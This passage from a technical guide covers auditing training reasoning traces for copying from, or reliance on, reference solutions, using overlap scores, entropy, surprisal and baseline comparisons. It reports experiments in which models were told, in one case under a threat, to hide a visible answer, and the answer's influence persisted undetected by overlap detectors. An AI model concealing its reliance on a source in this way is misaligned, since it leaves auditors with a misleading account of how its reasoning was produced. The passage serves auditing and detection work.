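Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one removes 40 more copies and 88 more independent traces, or about two independent traces per copy. Moving from the middle threshold to the loosest removes only 20 more copies but 392 more independent traces, or about 20 per copy. The developer should stop loosening the threshold when removing another copy no longer justifies losing the independent traces removed with it. The developer should also check which problems lose the most traces, since a filter that removes mostly traces from easy problems changes what the student learns.

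A filter with high recall can still leave a source text in the data if many traces copied it. Metales and colleagues studied this problem in models that keep learning from the news, where reprints of one false story can pass for independent confirmation. Their first detector caught 92% of reprints they had edited the way client newspapers edit agency stories. If its misses are independent, it has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) of missing at least one of ten copies. In their simulation, a learner that accepted any claim with two apparently independent reports accepted 57% of the lies that came with ten copies.

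Misses may not be independent. Metales and colleagues had a model reword each of 20 articles ten times, and their second detector missed 6% of the rewrites. If the misses had been independent, 46% of the articles would have had at least one undetected rewrite, but only three (15%) did. The misses were concentrated in those three, probably because some articles are easier to disguise than others. Twenty articles are too few to generalise from, but a developer should count how many source texts remain in the filtered data, as well as how many copied traces.

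Accusing a supplier requires much stronger evidence. Suppose a supplier promises that its model never saw the reference solutions, and the auditor's detector flags 40 of its 1,000 traces. If F is 1%, the auditor would expect about 10 flags and would almost never see 40 by chance. But if the supplier used a different model with an F of 5%, about 50 flags would be expected. An auditor who does not know the supplier's model should therefore use the highest F among the plausible models. The auditor must also rule out recitation from training data.

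Even with an F of 1%, up to a quarter of the 40 flagged traces would have been flagged even without the source text, so the evidence supports a claim about the collection but not about any particular trace. To accuse the supplier of copying in specific traces, the auditor should control the chance of even one false accusation. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, with a large baseline set, this requires a cut-off close to the tolerated chance divided by the number of traces tested. For a 5% chance across 1,000 traces, the cut-off is 0.00005, which requires about 20,000 baseline traces. If the auditor instead picks 20 traces at random before scoring any, a cut-off of 0.0025 and about 400 baseline traces are enough.

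To estimate how common copying is, the auditor does not need high precision, because the prevalence formula subtracts the expected false alarms. Statistical error still depends on the threshold when copying is rare. With 1,000 exposed and 1,000 baseline traces and a true prevalence of 2%, the margin of error is about ±2.4 percentage points at the loosest threshold in the first table and ±1.2 at the strictest. At 30% prevalence, all three thresholds give a margin of about ±4 points, and an error in the assumed recall is likely to matter more. If recall is 0.60 instead of the assumed 0.80, an estimate of 30% should be 41%.

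## Reliance on the source that overlap scores miss

A model can use a source text without repeating any of it, for example by choosing its approach to the pencil problem based on the answer in the source. An auditor can look for this reliance in the probabilities the model assigns to each token, if they are available.

### Entropy and surprisal

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/16 has 4 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. It is 2 bits if four tokens each have a probability of 1/4, and zero if one token has a probability of 1.

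Peng and colleagues use these quantities to define two measures. Trajectory anchoring is the average fall in entropy when the answer is visible:

trajectory anchoring = average over positions of (entropy without the answer − entropy with the answer)

Suppose a trace consists of four tokens, "Each classroom gets 21". Seeing the answer doesn't change the model's predictions for the first three. At the fourth, the model without the answer assigns equal probability to 18, 20, 21 and 24, so the entropy is 2 bits. With the answer, it assigns all the probability to 21, so the entropy is zero. The average fall in entropy across the four tokens is 2/4, or 0.5 bits. To save computation on real traces, Peng and colleagues measured the fall at only five positions, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

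Probabilistic anchoring is the share of the answer's surprisal that the trace removes:

probabilistic anchoring = (answer's surprisal given the question − its surprisal given the question and trace) ÷ its surprisal given the question

If the model assigns the answer 21 a probability of 1/16 given only the question and 1/2 given the question and the trace, the surprisal falls from 4 bits to 1. This is a three-quarters reduction, so the score is 0.75. For longer answers, the formula uses the average surprisal per token. A trace that makes the answer less likely scores zero.

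A correct baseline trace on the pencil problem would also make 21 very easy to predict, so a high probabilistic score alone is not evidence of reliance. The reference answers in this study were mostly long replies to open-ended requests, and traces written without seeing them reduced the answers' surprisal by only 0.26% on average.

### Four reference conditions

To interpret the scores, Peng and colleagues built four kinds of text, knowing in advance how each depended on the answer. Two were real model outputs, the baseline traces and the answer itself used as a trace. The other two were artificial controls. The first was a baseline trace with a jumble of terms from the answer added at the end, which should make the answer easy to predict without affecting most of the trace. The second was the opening of the answer with most of its content words replaced by placeholders, which should make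 each token predictable from the answer while revealing little of the answer.

The researchers also converted all the measures to a scale from 0 to 100. The average for baseline traces sets the zero point. The median of the averages for the four main ways of writing traces with the answer in view is 50, and 100 is twice as far from zero. For the trajectory measure, in hundredths of the original unit, these points are 2.30, 33.09 and 63.88. Traces from the neutral prompt averaged 31.54, which converts to

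100 × (31.54 − 2.30) ÷ (63.88 − 2.30) = 47.5

The answer is used as a trace to check the top of the scale, not to define it. The table shows the results with probabilities from Qwen3-8B.

| Text scored as a trace | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline trace | 15.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline trace with answer terms added | 93.8 | 69.8 | 100 |
| Answer with most content words masked | 6.8 | 100 | 34.5 |
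| The answer itself | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The lexical score is the word-overlap score from earlier sections. Its baseline average is above zero here because the conversion sets scores below the zero point to zero before averaging.

The masked answer has a lower lexical score than an ordinary baseline trace, although a program made it directly from the answer. An overlap detector would classify it as independent, but it scores at the top of the trajectory scale. The other control should have had a low trajectory score but reached 69.8, so the two measures are less separate than intended.

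### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues compared four prompts, all of which showed the model the answer. With the neutral prompt, the model had to explain how to reach the solution. The suppression prompt added an instruction, repeated three times, not to state or hint at anything from the solution. A stronger version included a threat that the "Almighty Ruler" would severely punish any leak. With the fourth prompt, the model had to write an abstract outline first, listing steps such as planning, inference and checking without their results, and then write a trace that followed it.

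| Prompt | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the lexical overlap, but the answer became about a tenth more useful for predicting the trace. An auditor who saw only the overlap score would conclude that the instruction had helped a little. Writing an outline first lowered all three scores.

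The probabilistic differences are small before conversion. Neutral traces reduced the answer's surprisal by 5.8% and outlined traces by 4.6%. Peng and colleagues also classify a trace as authentic reasoning if its trajectory and probabilistic scores are both below 50, which was true of 38.0% of neutral traces and 54.8% of outlined ones. Since the score of 50 comes from the same four prompts, these shares can be used to rank the prompts but not to tell how many traces contain genuine reasoning.

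### What students learned from the traces

Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote 100,000 training traces with each prompt. Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned that model to write outlined traces more reliably. The table shows some results for two students. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps to instructions over a long conversation.

| Traces used for training | ArenaHard, Qwen3-8B | MultiChallenge, Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025, Qwen3-32B |
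|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| Hide the answer | 51.5 | 35.5 | 52.5 |
| Hide the answer, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 49.2 |
| Outline first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 56.7 |
| Outline first, fine-tuned writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 59.2 |

All four students did worse on MultiChallenge when trained on suppressed traces than on neutral ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But all four did slightly better on ArenaHard, so a higher trajectory score did not mean worse training data in general. Outlined traces were at least as good as neutral ones throughout. On AIME, however, training on any version of the traces left Qwen3-32B well below its score of 73.3 before this training.

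The scores relate only indirectly to these results, because they are for traces by Qwen3-4B, while the students learned from traces by Qwen3-235B. The fine-tuned writer's training examples also came from reasoning by Qwen3-Max, a stronger model, so some of the gain in the last row may reflect that model's reasoning.

### Does hiding the answer keep it in mind?

Peng and colleagues explain the higher trajectory scores by analogy with a psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking that they aren't. A model told to hide an answer might likewise check each token against it. If so, the model should attend more to the answer as it writes, and its internal activations should carry more information about the answer. Peng and colleagues leave testing these predictions to future work.

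Trace length cannot explain why suppressed traces have higher trajectory scores than neutral ones. Longer traces score slightly lower, but suppressed traces would need to be about 500 tokens shorter than neutral ones to account for the difference, and neutral traces average only about 380 tokens.

Another possibility is that suppression changes how early the trace reveals the answer. Suppose two traces rely on the answer equally, but one opens with "The answer should be 21" and the other leaves 21 until the end. Once the first trace has stated the number, showing the model the answer barely helps it predict the later tokens. In the second trace, it could help throughout. The second trace would then have the higher trajectory score without any extra checking.

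The data only weakly support this idea for suppressed traces. Halfway through, suppressed traces had made the answer almost as predictable as neutral traces had, with gains of 0.054 and 0.055 bits per answer token respectively. The idea may explain more of the result for outlined traces, which had already gained 0.035 bits a tenth of the way through, twice as much as neutral traces. This left less for the visible answer to add.

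A change of format can also move the scores in opposite directions. In a separate experiment, the model filled in typed fields, which a program then turned into a trace. Compared with structural guidance in ordinary language, the fields lowered the lexical score from 35.6 to 26.5 and raised the trajectory score from 31.7 to 36.5. That rise is about as large as the one from telling the model to hide the answer. In addition to this prohibition, the suppression prompt omits the neutral prompt's request for reasoning "from the question to your solutions", which could account for some of its effect.

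The effect was much smaller when Qwen3-8B supplied the probabilities. The trajectory score rose from 49.6 to 50.8 with the suppression prompt and to 50.4 with the threat. The lexical scores were identical to those in the main experiment, which suggests that Qwen3-8B scored the same traces. Two other variants, QA-SUP and PG-SUP, had slightly lower trajectory scores than the neutral prompt, even though Peng and colleagues use SUP to mean suppression.

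Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also rated how much 500 traces from each method seemed to depend on the answer. Claude's average rating was 3.56 for neutral traces and 3.59 for suppressed ones, while GPT's was 4.48 for neutral traces and 4.38 for suppressed ones. Both differences are small enough to be chance. The finding that hiding the answer does not remove its influence is therefore better supported than the claim that hiding it strengthens that influence.

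It is also unclear why the outline helped. The outline prompt is far longer than the others, and it is partly a suppression prompt because it asks the model not to reuse the answer's surface wording. In a more direct test, Peng and colleagues swapped the visible answer for a different one, regenerated the trace, and measured how much its content words changed on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was 0.90 with the neutral prompt and 0.86 with the outline. Two traces written with the same answer would also differ, and without that comparison it is hard to know how much of the 0.86 is due to the swap. Testing the suppression prompts too would show whether they make traces more sensitive to the answer.

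### Reliance learned in training

A source text can also influence traces written long after it has left the prompt. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026) put hints into training data. A demonstrator model wrote solutions to competition problems, while a stronger tutor model compared them with a reference solution. When the demonstrator stopped making progress, the tutor cut the trace back to its last useful paragraph and inserted a hint, rewritten in the demonstrator's style. The demonstrator then continued. Of the 2,130 finished traces, 1,362 contained at least one hint.

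They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on these traces and tested it on new problems without hints. The two students trained on filtered versions of the data wrote hint-like passages in 30.5% and 23.1% of their proof attempts. Students trained without hints wrote none. The students differed only in their training data, so the hinted traces clearly caused these passages.

The passages did not repeat the tutor's wording. Mahdavi and colleagues measured surprisal in nats, which use natural logarithms. For the student with the 30.5% rate, the tutor's hints averaged 1.77 nats per token, equivalent to a probability of about 17%, while the student's own hint-like passages averaged 0.06 nats, or about 94%. An appendix gives 0.26 nats for the student's passages, which matches the value from before training, but the gap is large with either figure.

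This comparison has a weakness, because a model usually assigns high probability to text it wrote itself. A better test of whether the student had memorised any of the tutor's wording would compare hints from the training data with similar hints the student had never seen. If both had a surprisal of 1.77 nats, there would be no sign of memorisation.

A copy detector that searched for the tutor's hints would probably miss these passages. Comparing prompts with and without a hint would not isolate the habit either, because the student writes such passages even without a hint. An auditor needs a differently trained model for the baseline, as with the recited solutions.

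The effect on entropy also differs from what the trajectory measure looks for. Training made most of the student's text more predictable, but in the paragraphs after a hint-like passage, high-entropy tokens rose from 17 to 35 per thousand. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the student learned to mark a difficult point and then explore. An auditor who treated low entropy as the sign of reliance would miss this effect.

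They also matched each proof to one of several known approaches to check whether hints had narrowed the students' choice of method. Students trained on the filtered data tried 3.38 and 3.42 approaches per problem, compared with 3.40 for a student trained on ordinary traces from the demonstrator. The number fell to 3.09 with unfiltered data, though that drop could be due to chance. Counting approaches is a useful addition to an audit because it can detect a shared method even when the wording differs.

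### Why likelihood needs a baseline as well

A source text in the prompt may make a trace more likely for reasons unrelated to its content. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, tested this on 400 mathematical traces. They kept each trace fixed and measured how each token's probability changed when the prompt included a verdict on the solution. One verdict called the solution correct and brilliant, and the other incorrect and terrible.

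Most of the changes in token probability came from having a verdict in the prompt, whether it was praise or blame. Only 8% to 10% of tokens changed noticeably under both verdicts, and 91% to 96% of those moved in the same direction. If the changes had reflected the content of the verdict, praise and blame should often have moved a token's probability in opposite directions.

The large changes were often on discourse words such as "But", "So", "Wait" and "Therefore", while the list of tokens that barely changed was mostly digits and arithmetic signs. He and colleagues report counts rather than rates, so common tokens such as commas appear in both lists, but the contrast is still clear. One likely reason is that the text before a number often determines it. After "14 × 12 =", a capable model will assign high probability to 168 whether or not the solution is in its context. Copying that equation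 would raise an overlap score considerably but barely change a likelihood measure.

These figures may not carry over to an audit, because verdicts are not source texts. However, He and colleagues repeated the analysis with correct and incorrect reference solutions and report reaching the same conclusions.

Peng and colleagues found another reason to use a baseline when they revised their study. An earlier version used a measure based on how entropy rises and falls within a trace, without comparing prompts. Suppression seemed to increase the answer's influence, with scores of 55.9 for the neutral prompt and 57.4 for suppression. After they calibrated the measure against baseline traces, the scores were 10.9 and 10.7. They dropped the measure, partly because it was also sensitive to trace length.

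Their trajectory measure compares a prompt that includes an answer with one that doesn't, so it may partly reflect the effect of seeing any answer. That effect seems small for baseline traces, whose entropy hardly fell when the answer was added. It could be larger for exposed traces, since a visible answer can change a model's style.

An auditor can remove much of this effect by scoring the same trace with a substitute text:

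source-specific gain = [log p(trace | problem, source text) − log p(trace | problem, substitute text)] ÷ number of tokens in the trace

Suppose a pencil trace has an average log-probability of −0.31 nats per token with an empty slot, −0.29 with the apple solution and −0.20 with the pencil solution. The pencil solution raises the average by 0.11 over an empty slot, but the apple solution also raises it by 0.02, so the source-specific gain is 0.09.

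Baseline traces can have a positive gain too, because some happen to follow the same route as the source text. The auditor should therefore calculate the gain for each baseline trace and rank the exposed trace among them. If 5 of 100 baseline traces have a gain of 0.09 or more, the rank p-value is 6/101, or about 0.06.

### Combining overlap with likelihood

In the table, "high" means high compared with baseline traces on the same problem.

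| Overlap | Source-specific gain | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Copying, if other explanations for the shared wording can be excluded |
| High | Not high | Shared wording that the model found likely without the source text |
| Not high | High | Source reliance without much repeated wording |
| Not high | Not high | Neither copying nor reliance |

When the overlap score and the gain are both high, the model may still have taken only the method from the source text. As with overlap scores, an auditor can test this by using an abstract hint as the substitute text. If the gain remains high, a long shared passage is good evidence of copying.

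High overlap without a high gain is common when a problem has one obvious solution or the model has memorised the source text. The model could still have copied, but if it gave each token a probability of 95% without the source, the source could add at most 0.05 nats per token. Copying would then be hard to detect with the likelihood measure.

A copy detector misses cases of high gain without high overlap. Such a case is evidence that the source text influenced the trace, but it does not justify an accusation of copying. It also cannot show that the model would have failed without the source text, since the model might have reached the same answer another way.

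If neither is high, the model may still have relied on the source text at a single decisive point. Suppose seeing the answer 21 makes a model reject a wrong route, which raises the log-probability of one word, "Wait", by 1 nat. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, that gain averages only 0.001 nats per token, too little to distinguish from the ordinary differences between baseline traces. An auditor can look for such points by listing the tokens with the largest gains, provided they search the baseline traces in the same way.
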